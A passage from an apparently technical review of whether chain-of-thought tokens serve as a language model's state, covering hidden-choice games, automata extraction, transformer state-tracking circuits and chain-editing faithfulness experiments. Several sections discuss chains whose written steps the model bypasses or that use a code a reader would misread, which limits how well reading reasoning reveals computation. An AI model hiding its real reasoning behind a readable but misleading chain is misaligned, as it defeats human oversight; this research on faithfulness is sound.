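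The list of moves determines the position but doesn't give it to the model in a form it can use straight away. Both accounts can therefore be right. The complete text determines everything that follows, as Levy and colleagues say. But a single token usually passes on very little of the computation that produced it, and if the model draws the token at random, the token also contains information that was not in the hidden state.

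In the account of Zhang and colleagues, chain of thought closes part of the gap by translating the hidden state into a string and back:

h_n^(m) → o_(1:k) → h_(n+k)^(1)

The superscripts stand for layers. The model converts the result in its top layer, m, into k tokens, and in the next passes it turns those tokens back into vectors, starting at layer 1. In the chess example, it would describe the board before choosing a move. How much information carries over depends on what the model writes down.

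Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without a chain of thought on tasks from automata theory. In one task, a small state-tracking problem, the model had to follow a series of moves around a ring and name the final position. With a chain of thought, accuracy rose from 24% to 100% on this task, from 48% to 92% on parity, and from 0% to 56% on multiplication. The inputs were short, and the complete problem stayed in the context along with the chain. The results therefore show that writing a chain helps, but not that the chain alone would have been enough.

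Zhang and colleagues think that chain of thought can imitate recurrence only if the vocabulary is expressive enough. They mention protein models, whose tokens are the 20 amino acids, and chess models, whose tokens are only moves. The 400 ordered pairs of amino acids are enough to represent the 120 cup orders, but protein sequences contain no convention for writing down cup orders, so the model has nothing to learn one from. Ordinary text, in contrast, contains many examples of people writing down intermediate results.

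### Thinking of a number

Sampling matters most when a model has to choose something without writing it down. In Shkolnikov's version, the user asks the model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Later the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7.

Suppose the program always takes the most probable token until that last question and samples only the final answer. All runs of the game are then identical up to the question, including every activation. If some runs end with 7 and others with 3, the difference must have arisen when the program sampled the answer, and no run contained a choice of its own before that. In a LessWrong discussion, *There is no one there*, one contributor compares this to waking up with no memory of the previous day and reading in a transcript that you had thought of a number. The transcript doesn't include the number, so you can't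 know what it was.

The argument rules out only a hidden choice that differs between runs while the text stays the same. The prompt and the weights could still determine a number, and the activations at "DONE" could already represent it. That number would be the same in every run with the same text.

Baldelli and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem about games in which the host keeps a secret. Suppose the conversation so far is compatible with both GALAXY and JUNGLE, and the player asks whether the secret word contains an A. The correct answer is yes if the host chose GALAXY and no if it chose JUNGLE. But a model that receives only the conversation gets the same input in both cases, so it has the same probability of answering yes in both and can't be reliably right in both.

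They conclude that such a model cannot both keep the secret open and answer consistently with a fixed word. This holds if the word can vary between runs. A model that always chose GALAXY after the same opening could do both, and so could one that hid its word in the phrasing of its first reply.

The two words come from a game of Hangman that Baldelli and colleagues played with Gemini 3 in November 2025. The interface showed a summary of the model's reasoning. On the first turn, the model picked GALAXY. When the player asked about the letter A on the second turn, it answered no and reasoned as if the word were JUNGLE. The model had written down its choice, but that choice did not carry over to the next turn.

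### Experiments with hidden choices

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, tested 17 models on the number game. Each conversation began with a request to think of an integer from 1 to 10 and a prewritten reply claiming that the model had done so. In separate runs, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If the model held a number in every run and answered honestly, the ten rates of "yes" should add up to about 1. For 11 models the sum was below 0.05, and seven of these never said yes.

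One version of GPT-4o reached a total of 1.085, close to the correct value of 1, but this was probably a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 with a range of only three numbers and 0.08 with 20. A total near 1 would also be weak evidence, because a model that answered yes at random one time in ten would reach it too.

In another test by Huang and colleagues, the model had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. In a control experiment where every question named the object, it still contradicted itself in 158 games. Most of the failures therefore probably came from poor comparisons, although Huang and colleagues attribute them to the lack of a stored object.

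The last test was a number trick. The models had to think of four numbers, duplicate and rearrange them as instructed, and name two of them, which are always equal if the model follows the steps correctly. Without written reasoning, no model got more than 26% right. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long chain of thought first, got all 150 cases right. But it didn't need to choose any numbers at the start, because the trick works with any four. It could pick them after the last instruction and then do all the steps in writing.

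Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tracked the hidden choice through a whole game. The model had to choose one of ten numbers or one of ten named things and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they asked in a copy of the conversation which option the model had chosen, and the original game continued without this question. They turned off sampling in the answering model wherever its provider allowed it. GPT-4o's reported choice changed on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with named things, and at least once in every game.

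Luo and colleagues interpret these answers as the model's internal belief, which drifts during the game. Shkolnikov objects that asking the question changes the text and therefore the model's state. The answer shows what the model favours after reading the question, and there may have been no earlier belief to drift. For non-reasoning models, Shkolnikov's reading seems more plausible, since each turn gives the model a different text from which to produce a number.

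Still, training can make the answers more stable. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers close to what they were at the first question. The reported number then changed on 14% of turns instead of 37%, but it changed at least once in 95% of games. A model can learn to derive the same number from the opening of the conversation every time, which requires no memory outside the text.

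Baldelli and colleagues used Hangman to test what happens when the program keeps the choice, with four open models and 50 games for each condition. After four turns, they split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked the model for the secret word, and in the others they asked about five possible words, including the one the model had revealed. A model passed if it said yes only to that word.

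| What the model could read | Games passed, across the four models |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 2–12% |
| The conversation and its earlier hidden reasoning | 82–98% |
| The conversation and a private note that it rewrote every turn | 76–100% |

The private note was usually shorter than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the full reasoning. In one game it contained the secret word, "planet", the number of lives left, the guessed letters and the current pattern. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve facts from a conversation, scored 0–14%, no better than having no memory. They recorded the letters the player had guessed but not the secret word, which had never appeared in the conversation.

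The results were less clear when the models played patients with a secret illness. A stored state helps only if the model also uses it correctly, and one Qwen model tended to reveal the diagnosis, which counted as a failure. It passed only 18% of games with the private note and 16% with its full reasoning.

Some guessing games don't require the model to pick a word. In the version of twenty questions from *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), the model loses as soon as an answer contradicts its earlier ones. It could play perfectly by making sure that at least one word still fits all its answers. The state is then the set of words that still fit, which the model can work out from the public conversation.

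### Three separate claims

Calling the tokens a state can mean that the full sequence is a state, that a small part of it is a state, or that this part also means what a reader takes it to mean. In the cup task, some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose three models process the swaps from the earlier example and write one line after each swap. The third model writes in a code that it can read, where each letter from B to E stands for the one before it and A stands for E.

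| Lines the model writes | Is the full sequence a state? | Is the newest line enough to continue? | Does it mean what it appears to mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| done, done, done | Yes | No | |
| CBADE, CBEDA, CDEBA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DCBEA, DCAEB, DEACB | Yes | Yes | No |

Every answer in the first column would be "yes" for any text a transformer writes, as long as the sequence includes the prompt. The argument from the generation loop establishes only this.

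Whether a small part of the token sequence is enough depends on the model and the task, and must be tested by experiment. The private notes in Hangman come close to showing that a small part can be enough, since a few dozen readable tokens supplied what the models were missing. But the public conversation also stayed in the context, so the notes were not the only source of information.

A person who reads a chain of thought to find out what a model is doing relies on the claim about meaning. Levy and colleagues reject that claim as a general assumption, and illustrate the same point as the code above with a series of Catalan numbers with a constant added to each. Tests that only erase text cannot show whether the claim is true. The model in the last row could continue correctly from "DEACB" alone, even though a reader who took the line literally would put all five cups in the wrong place.

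## From written steps to a state machine in small trained transformers

A readable chain of thought shows which states a model wrote down for one list of swaps. Predicting what the model will do with another list also requires knowing the rule it uses to get from each state to the next. Researchers extracted such rules from recurrent networks, and several groups have since looked for them in small transformers that write out their steps.

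### What a state-machine explanation has to supply

To explain a network as a state machine, a researcher has to supply four things:

1. a finite set of states, with a way of telling which one the network is in
2. sufficiency, so that histories ending in the same state have the same futures
3. a transition rule that also predicts cases nobody has observed
4. a mechanism, which means an account of how the network holds the state, fetches the next input and applies the rule

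In the cup task, swapping positions 1 and 2 twice leaves the order unchanged. A network whose states are the 120 cup orders must therefore continue any list the same way whether or not these two swaps come first. If the continuations differ, the network distinguishes between histories that lead to the same automaton state, so the 120 orders are not its states.

A written trace gives the states of one run but not the rule that produces them. Three swaps show three of the 1,200 entries in the transition table, and 1,000 random swaps show only about 680, because many entries repeat. Exchanging the letters in the two named positions explains every line, so a reader can easily guess the other entries, but the network may not behave as cups do in cases that nobody has checked.

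Two networks can also produce identical chains by different mechanisms, as long as neither makes a mistake. One might write each line by swapping two letters in the previous one, while the other works out every order from the list of swaps and never uses what it has written. A researcher can tell them apart by changing one line and seeing whether the next line changes with it.

### Automata from recurrent networks

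Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted automata by splitting the range of each hidden unit into a few intervals, which divides the space of hidden vectors into cells. Starting from the network's initial vector, they fed in each input symbol, noted which cell the new vector fell into, and continued from every cell they had not yet seen. Each cell they reached became a state, and each move between cells became a transition. They then used a standard algorithm to merge states that gave the same result for every continuation of the input.

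If a cell is too large, it contains vectors with different futures, so sufficiency fails. But making the cells smaller quickly produces too many of them. For a network with 100 hidden units, even two intervals per unit give about 10^30 cells.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) starts from the network's outputs instead. It uses Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm, which learns an automaton through two kinds of queries. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular string, and an equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on all strings.

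L\* arranges the answers to membership queries in a table. For a network that accepts strings with an odd number of 1s, part of the table looks like this:

| String so far | Accepted now? | Accepted after one more 1? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | No | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 11 | No | Yes |

The empty string and 11 have the same answers for every continuation tried so far, so L\* puts them in the same state. This applies the sufficiency criterion to those continuations.

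Membership queries only require running the network, but equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues answer them with a finite abstraction of the network, which groups its hidden vectors into regions. They look for a string on which the proposed automaton and the abstraction disagree, then run the network on it to see which is wrong. L\* corrects the automaton if it is at fault, and otherwise the program divides a region more finely. Weiss and colleagues report that the method extracts accurate automata even from networks with large state vectors, where small differences matter.

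Part of a recurrent network's mechanism is known from the start, because its state is always in the hidden vector. An automaton extracted from the network describes how that state is updated, but doesn't explain how the weights compute the update.

### Shortcuts in a single forward pass

A transformer that answers in one pass has no vector of this kind. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied what such a transformer learns instead. The models read a list of inputs and output the state after each one. A network could do this by applying one transition per layer, which takes as many layers as there are inputs. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the list.

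One shortcut, the pairwise tree that Brösamle and Eckstein also use, works for every automaton and needs logarithmic depth. It combines changes of state without first computing the states, so each intermediate result applies to any starting order. The network still outputs the cup order after every swap, but it doesn't compute any order from the previous one.

Other automata allow shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the list. Parity is one example, because a single layer can do the counting. Another is a corridor of n squares, where each input moves a walker one step left or right and a step into a wall has no effect. Two layers can find the last time the walker was at a wall and work out the current position from there.

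Liu and colleagues proved that constant-depth shortcuts exist for a large class of automata, called solvable automata. An older theorem by Krohn and Rhodes breaks each solvable automaton into counters that wrap around and memory cells that an input can overwrite, with information flowing between them in only one direction. The five-cup automaton is not solvable, as one would expect from the TC0 limit.

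Liu and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with up to 16 layers, to simulate 19 automata in a single pass on lists of 100 inputs. One of the automata tracked rearrangements of five objects. Training was unstable, but the best of 20 runs got more than 99% right for every automaton. The researchers did not work out the learned algorithms in full, but in the corridor task they found attention heads that detected the walls. Li, Guo and Andreas later looked inside models that they had trained to compose permutations. Some had learned something close to the pairwise method, and others first used parity to rule out some of the answers.

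These solutions often failed outside the training conditions. Models trained on strings with about as many 0s as 1s got parity wrong more often when the proportion changed, and their accuracy depended on the number of 1s. That suggests they had learned to count the 1s and to map only familiar counts to odd or even. If so, the two-state parity machine describes them correctly only on strings with familiar counts. The network would continue differently from two strings that both leave the machine in the state "even" if one had an unfamiliar count.

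The models also got worse on longer strings. But *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* warns against attributing such errors to the complexity theorems, because the theorems don't establish why a model fails on a particular finite test.

### State that moves up through the layers

Alternatively, a transformer could update a state step by step within one pass. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that this pushes the state into ever higher layers. If the order after one swap appears in layer 2, the order after two swaps can appear no earlier than layer 3, and eventually the network runs out of layers.

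A state in a high layer is also hard to use at later positions. In one example from Mozer and colleagues, Fred takes out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Lepori and colleagues had found that the meaning of "bank" was still ambiguous in the lower layers of a Gemma model and was resolved to a river bank only in higher layers. When the user then asks whether Fred will find a cash machine there, the lower layers at the new tokens have no access to the resolved meaning. Mozer and colleagues think this is why a model may answer as though Fred had gone to a financial bank.

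Both cases make it hard to extract an automaton. When the state moves up through the layers, a different layer, with different weights, updates it at each step. When the network uses a shortcut, it doesn't compute each state from the previous one.

Writing the state down avoids both problems. Liu and colleagues also trained transformers to write down each state, with attention that favoured recent tokens. These models learned the step-by-step solution and kept perfect accuracy on parity strings that were longer than those in training or had a different proportion of 1s.

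*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested open language models on three tasks with 60 states each. In A5, the states are the arrangements of five objects reachable by an even number of swaps. Z60 works like a dial with 60 positions. A4 × Z5 combines the 12 such arrangements of four objects with a five-position dial. Only A5 lacks a constant-depth shortcut, but the models solved all three tasks about equally often with a full chain. Replacing the chain with meaningless filler reduced their accuracy to the baseline on all three, although the researchers had expected almost no drop on the two tasks that have a shortcut.

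### A retrieval circuit in a two-layer transformer

In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) looked for the step-by-step mechanism in transformers with two layers, one attention head per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. The models learned to copy bits, compute parity and do arithmetic modulo 11. In the arithmetic task, the new state is the old state times the input, plus 1, modulo 11. Starting from 0, the inputs 2, 3 and 5 give the states 1, 4 and 10. The last state is 10 because 4 × 5 + 1 is 21, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11. Each training sequence contained up to 32 inputs, an end-of-input marker and the correct states in order.

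As in Merrill and Sabharwal's theoretical construction, the newest token is the previous state, and the network has to find input t. Cabannes and colleagues describe how two layers can do this:

1. The first attention head looks up the position of the end marker.
2. The first feed-forward network subtracts this from the current position to get t.
3. The second attention head fetches input t.
4. The second feed-forward network combines this input with the previous state and computes the new one.

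Suppose there are 29 inputs and the end marker is at position 30. After the model has written four states, its newest token is at position 34. The network calculates 34 − 30 + 1 = 5 and fetches the fifth input. Cabannes and colleagues call this an iteration head. It does the same job as Merrill and Sabharwal's layer-norm hash, but its weights were learned in training.

The trained models' attention matched this description closely and hardly changed with the content of the input. Accuracy stayed perfect when Cabannes and colleagues blocked every attention route except the ones in the description, but it fell almost to chance when they blocked the first head's route to the marker or the second head's route to input t. This is good evidence of sufficiency, because the model could write the next state without attending to any of the earlier ones.

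Cabannes and colleagues also showed that the second feed-forward network held the rule for computing the new state. They took a model trained to copy and retrained only that network on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data, with the unchanged attention layers fetching the network's inputs. On other tasks, parts of the second attention layer and the final conversion into tokens also helped to compute the new state.

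The retrieval circuit can also make a new task easier to learn. The model needed about 1,000 passes through the data to learn parity from scratch, but fewer than 300 in total when it spent the first 200 on modular arithmetic. Cabannes and colleagues think parity is hard to learn because many circuits can solve it, which pull training in different directions. The order of the inputs matters in the arithmetic task, which rules out many of those circuits.

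Not every model learned the standard circuit. When the vectors were small, the second head sometimes attended only to every other input. This could still work because the first layer had copied each input to the next position. A one-layer transformer also learned to write correct parity chains, although it can't contain the two-layer circuit. So we can't tell from even a perfect chain of states which mechanism produced it.

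### Neurons that match states

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained a larger model, the 12-layer, 124-million-parameter GPT-2, on the groups A5, A4 × Z5 and Z60. The input is a list of group elements, and the model writes the running product after each one. For A5, each input element rearranges the five objects, and each written token names the resulting arrangement.

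When the model wrote out its states, it got nearly every sequence completely right, including sequences with 100 times as many steps as it had layers. Transformers that had only looped layers, built-in recurrence or pause tokens failed on longer sequences.

To check for shortcuts, Zhang, Du and colleagues sorted the inputs into subsets, used only one subset in each training sequence, and mixed the subsets at test time. The transformer handled the mixed sequences perfectly, while an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, did not. The training data still contained every possible transition, so the test shows that the model can combine familiar transitions in new ways. A stricter test of the rule would leave some pairs of state and input out of training. In the cup task, for example, one could train the model to swap positions 1 and 3 in most arrangements of the cups and test that swap in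 the rest.

The researchers located the relevant parts of the network with activation patching, which involves running the model on two different prompts, copying one component's activations from one run into the other, and measuring how the answer changes. The parts that mattered most were the first feed-forward network at the position of the current input and the last few feed-forward networks at the newest token. The last one produced 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

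Patching individual attention heads had little effect, but the model still needs attention to fetch its input. A simple classifier could recover the current input from the later layers at the newest token with above 90% accuracy, but this fell to almost zero when Zhang, Du and colleagues blocked attention to that input.

They then compared single neurons with the transition table. A5 has 60 states and 60 inputs, which gives 3,600 state-input pairs, and exactly 60 of these lead to any given state. For each neuron, they took the 60 pairs in which it contributed most and compared them with the 60 that lead to each state. They assigned the neuron to a state if at least 12 pairs matched, where chance would give one match on average. They could assign 90% of the neurons in the last feed-forward network, and about 15.5% matched a state's pairs perfectly.

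To measure how well the network as a whole separated the states, they compared the sets of neurons that two prompts activated. If these sets are N and N', then

compression = |N ∩ N'| / |N ∪ N'|

for prompts that lead to the same state, and

distinction = 1 − |N ∩ N'| / |N ∪ N'|

for prompts that lead to different states. If one prompt activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 and the other 2, 3 and 4, the sets share two of four neurons, so both measures are 0.5. In the trained model, both were close to 1 on average at every step. The other two tasks and a larger GPT-2 gave similar results.

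These numbers are weaker evidence for an automaton than they seem. The next token is the next state's name, so any accurate model must separate the states near its output, however it computes them. The measures also compare prompts only at the same step, whereas a state in an automaton is the same at every step. Across the whole chain, only about a quarter of the neurons assigned to a state were active when that state occurred, which Zhang, Du and colleagues interpret to mean that the model uses different neurons at different steps.

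### False states and longer lists

Zhang, Du and colleagues ran more informative tests in which they put false states into the chain. When they changed any written state except the newest, the model still predicted the next one almost perfectly, so it had learned to ignore older states, as it should if the newest state is sufficient to determine the next. When they changed the newest state, accuracy fell to 0.017.

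This drop shows that the model depends on the newest state, but not that it applies the transition rule to it. In A5, the same input always takes different states to different results, so a model that correctly applied the rule to a false state would never write the true next state, and its accuracy would be 0. A model guessing at random among the 60 states would score 1/60, or about 0.017. Checking whether the model wrote the state that follows from the false one would distinguish these two cases.

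After training on chains that contained such errors, the model found the true next state in 89.6% of cases, but it did so partly by bypassing the written state. The model computes each state at the position before its token, and the activations from that position remain available even if someone later changes the token. When Zhang, Du and colleagues blocked the last layer's access to that earlier position, the correct next state almost disappeared from the activations. In this model, the newest token no longer holds the whole state, although the chains look the same as before.

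They also trained a model on chains with some states left out. A classifier could recover the next three states from the activations at the newest token, with later states appearing in higher layers. Suppressing a skipped state also removed the one after it, so the model still seems to have computed the skipped states in order without writing them down.

The automaton description failed on longer lists. Zhang, Du and colleagues trained a version on lists of up to 20 inputs without giving it explicit position information, and counted a list as correct only if every state was right.

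| Inputs in the list | LSTM | Transformer with written states |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 22 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 23 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The transition rule for A5 is the same at every step, so a model that follows the automaton fitted to it at length 20 should also score perfectly at length 30. The failure could come from retrieval, since the transformer has to find the right input in a longer list while the LSTM receives inputs one by one. But the neuron assignments also became less accurate beyond the training length, and Zhang, Du and colleagues did not find a single cause.

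### Intermediate numbers as variables

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) used tasks whose state consists of several numbers. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on long multiplication and on finding the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. For each cell in the grid, the model writes the best total, which is the cell's number plus the larger of the totals above and to the left. If those totals are 20 and 56 and the cell contains 61, it writes 117. In a grid with five columns, the original grid and the last five totals are always enough to continue.

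The model was almost always right with a chain, but without one it began to have trouble with products of three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. Removing words such as "digit" and "carry" from the training chains made little difference and sometimes improved results. The numbers, rather than the words, therefore seem to carry the computation forward.

Zhu and colleagues tested this directly by changing one number in a finished chain, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. They then compared its answer with the one the written procedure gives after the change. In 8493 × 7, for example, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, so the model writes 1 and carries 2. When they changed the carry to 4, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as the procedure requires.

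In multiplication, the predicted answer followed in 7,383 of 9,999 cases, or 74%. The success rate in the path problem was considerably higher. Zhu and colleagues sorted the failures in multiplication as follows:

| Reason for failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model took a shortcut past the changed number | 1,291 |
| It added the partial results incorrectly | 767 |
| A partial result didn't match the digits written before it | 496 |
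| Copying errors and others | 62 |

A shortcut here means giving a result directly without using the digits just written, which differs from the shallow solutions of Liu and colleagues. The model could do this when multiplying by 1 or 0. In one case, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit as expected, but the model still wrote the correct result for 7967 × 1000. The mismatched partial results may have been ordinary mistakes, or the model may have gone back to the original numbers there too.

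The chain therefore looks like column multiplication throughout, but the model follows that procedure only part of the time. On the easy lines, it does not use every carry it writes. Detecting this requires interventions, because both methods give the same answer when all the numbers are correct.

### How a model learns to retrieve and to apply the rule

In the networks described so far, attention fetches the next input and a feed-forward network applies the rule. *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model* (Forner, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) builds this division into a one-layer model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The input lists L actions and a single starting position, and the model writes the position after each action.

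Since the list and the chain advance together, the action the model needs is always exactly L tokens back. The attention head sees only positions and can learn this distance. For each action a, the model has a separate learnable matrix M_a. Attention gives the action a weight o_a, and the model multiplies the current position, written as a vector e_s, by the weighted sum of the matrices:

z = (Σ_a o_a M_a) e_s

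The predicted position is the one with the largest entry in z. For five cups, each matrix is 5 × 5. In a fully trained model, all the weight is on the right action, and each column of that action's matrix shows where the action moves a cup from one position. For example, the column for position 1 shows where a cup at position 1 goes.

Forner and colleagues describe training with three quantities. A is the average share of attention on the correct action, which is 1 after perfect learning and 1/L when the model chooses at random. R measures how closely the learned matrices match the correct ones, and S measures how much the learned matrix for one action resembles the correct matrices for other actions. They derive equations for how these quantities change during training, and their simulations closely match the predictions.

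At first, the attention head is unfocused and the model learns a rough mixture of the matrices for many actions. Attention then settles on the right distance, and the matrices can separate into individual rules. Accuracy on the whole chain rises suddenly late in training, though the parts improve more gradually. This can happen because errors compound over the steps. If errors are independent and never cancel out, 90% accuracy per step gives the correct final result in only 12% of 20-step chains, while 99% accuracy gives it in 82%.

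This model's mechanism is complete mainly because Forner and colleagues designed it that way. They fixed the token vectors and gave the rule its own module, and they present it as a model of state tracking, not of transformers in general. The learned distance also equals the length of the list, so a longer list would need a different distance. The iteration head of Cabannes and colleagues avoids this by subtracting the position of the end marker.

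*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) separates the two parts in training as well. In its proof, the feed-forward network first learns a single update, and attention then learns to find the right information for two-step chains. For some tasks, the model goes on to train itself on chains of 4, 8 and more steps. The proof shows that this training can produce a rule that works beyond the original length, but ordinary language models aren't trained this way.

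### Which requirements the studies meet

The four studies that trained models to write their steps meet the requirements to different degrees.

| Study | Sufficiency | Transition rule | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabannes and colleagues | Yes, in models with the standard circuit | Yes, for lengths within the training range | Retrieval explained, rule located |
| Zhang, Du and colleagues | Yes, but not after training on false states | Yes for new mixtures of inputs, no for longer lists | Main components located |
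| Zhu and colleagues | Partly, since the model bypasses some numbers | Predicts 74% of edited multiplications | Mostly open |
| Forner and colleagues | Built into the model | Learned as one matrix per action | Complete, but largely designed |

The table has no column for the set of states because the researchers supplied the states in every case. They wrote the training chains, chose what each line should contain and trained the model to reproduce it. In the permutation tasks, every state had its own token. The only open question was whether the model used the states it had learned to write, whereas Weiss and colleagues had to find the states of a recurrent network in its vectors.

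This kind of supervision may also make the tasks much easier to learn. Liu and colleagues hid some of the correct states while training their single-pass models. When few states were visible on the task with five objects, an LSTM remained accurate, but the transformers often failed to find a good solution. This result doesn't carry over directly to models that write their steps, but it is a reason not to assume that a transformer would learn the same neat states without being shown them.

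An ordinary chain of thought has no predefined list of states. Zhu and colleagues point out that tokens holding intermediate results are easy to identify in multiplication but much harder to identify in general text, where a sentence that contains no result may still bring up knowledge that the model uses later.

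## Erasing, editing and summarising the reasoning of large models

A large reasoning model may write thousands of words of calculation, planning and self-correction before it answers, and a reader can't tell from the text alone which of them the answer depends on. Researchers therefore change or remove parts of the text and observe what the model does next. These experiments can test a prediction from Levy and colleagues that, if the tokens are the state of the process, altering them should alter the computation that follows.

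### Three tests

| Test | What the researcher does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Changes one step and lets the model continue | Whether later steps use the changed text |
| Deletion | Removes steps and looks at the answer | Whether the answer depends on the removed text |
| Restarting | Discards everything but a short text and lets the model continue | Whether the short text is sufficient |

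In the cup task, suppose the model has written ABCDE, CBADE and CBEDA, and a researcher changes the last line to CEBDA. The next swap is of positions 2 and 4. A model that works from the written line will write CDBEA. If it writes the true order, CDEBA, it must have got that order from somewhere other than the edited line. If it writes anything else, the edit has probably just disrupted its computation. An experiment that only records whether the final answer was right can't distinguish the first case from the third.

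How to interpret a deletion test depends on whether the model must answer immediately. If it must and the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the deleted steps at that point. It may already have reached the answer, or it may be able to compute the steps within one forward pass. If the model can keep writing, it may regenerate the deleted steps before answering.

Restarting tests sufficiency most directly, but the strictness of the test depends on what text remains. In the cups example, a strict test would keep only the latest order of the cups and the remaining swaps. If the whole list of swaps stays, the model can ignore the latest order and start from the beginning. All the experiments on large language models described below leave the original question in place.

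### Truncated and corrupted chains

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) deleted and edited parts of the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model. Its chains averaged four sentences, far shorter than those of today's reasoning models. For the deletion test, they cut each chain after every sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. For the editing test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

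The table shows four of the eight multiple-choice tasks. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over all positions in the chain.

| Task | Accuracy without and with a chain | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% and 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% and 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% and 66% | 12% | 23% |
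| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% and 96% | 2% | 7% |

On every task, mistakes changed more answers than truncation did. Part of this difference may be due to chance, because the model sampled a new continuation after each mistake and could have reached a different answer even without the mistake.

On the algebra problems, the model often failed without a chain, so it had to rely on what it had written. It could answer the school science questions without one, and there the chain made almost no difference. Lanham and colleagues suggest this explanation, but it fits LogiQA less well, since the chain changed many answers there without making them more accurate. They also found that larger models depended less on their chains on most tasks, as one would expect if a larger model can do more of the computation in one pass.

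One example shows an edit affecting the reasoning that follows it. In the question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. After the edit, the chain gave the second figure as 20%. The model then calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. It used the 20% in the chain even though the question still contained the correct figure of 24%.

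How much a model depends on its text also varies with the form of the reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) used the same two tests on reasoning that the model had broken down into subquestions, and found that corrupting this reasoning changed the answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain.

### Sentences that change the outcome

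In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of single sentences in much longer chains. They used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and chose ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens.

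They first interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, 100 times per sentence. Calculations changed these answers more than any other kind of sentence did.

Then they let the model continue instead. They generated 100 continuations that kept sentence S and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence T in its place, and used only those where T meant something different from S. The importance of S is

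D_KL( p(answer | T instead of S) ‖ p(answer | S kept) )

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 if they are the same. Now the most important sentences were those in which the model made a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step. Calculations mattered less.

The two results are compatible. The measure gives a sentence a high score if it records a choice that could have gone differently. It does not test whether the model reads that sentence when it writes the next step. Once the model has decided to convert a number to decimal, it will do the conversion even if someone removes the conversion's first line, so removing that line hardly affects the final answer. A perfect chain for the cup task would contain no important lines by this measure, because the swaps determine every order and a model that has lost an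 order can work it out again.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first worked towards 20, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits. In sentence 13, it switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. The chance of a correct final answer rose sharply at that sentence, although the sentence contained no result. The decimal value, 419,430, has 19 binary digits. The model wrote that this conflicted with 20, checked its arithmetic, and explained in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count.

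Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. Blocking sentence 12, where the model decided to recheck the answer 20, strongly affected sentence 66. The model's state therefore included text from more than 50 sentences earlier, not just the newest line. But blocking attention puts the model in a situation it never encountered in training, and the results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average).

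### Models that repair wrong steps

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the chains of nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model could solve. They cut each chain at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven changes and let the model continue eight times. The model passed if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

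Two of the changes were meant to be harmless: a correct step written by another model, and a paraphrase of the entire chain so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and the start of a chain about an unrelated topic.

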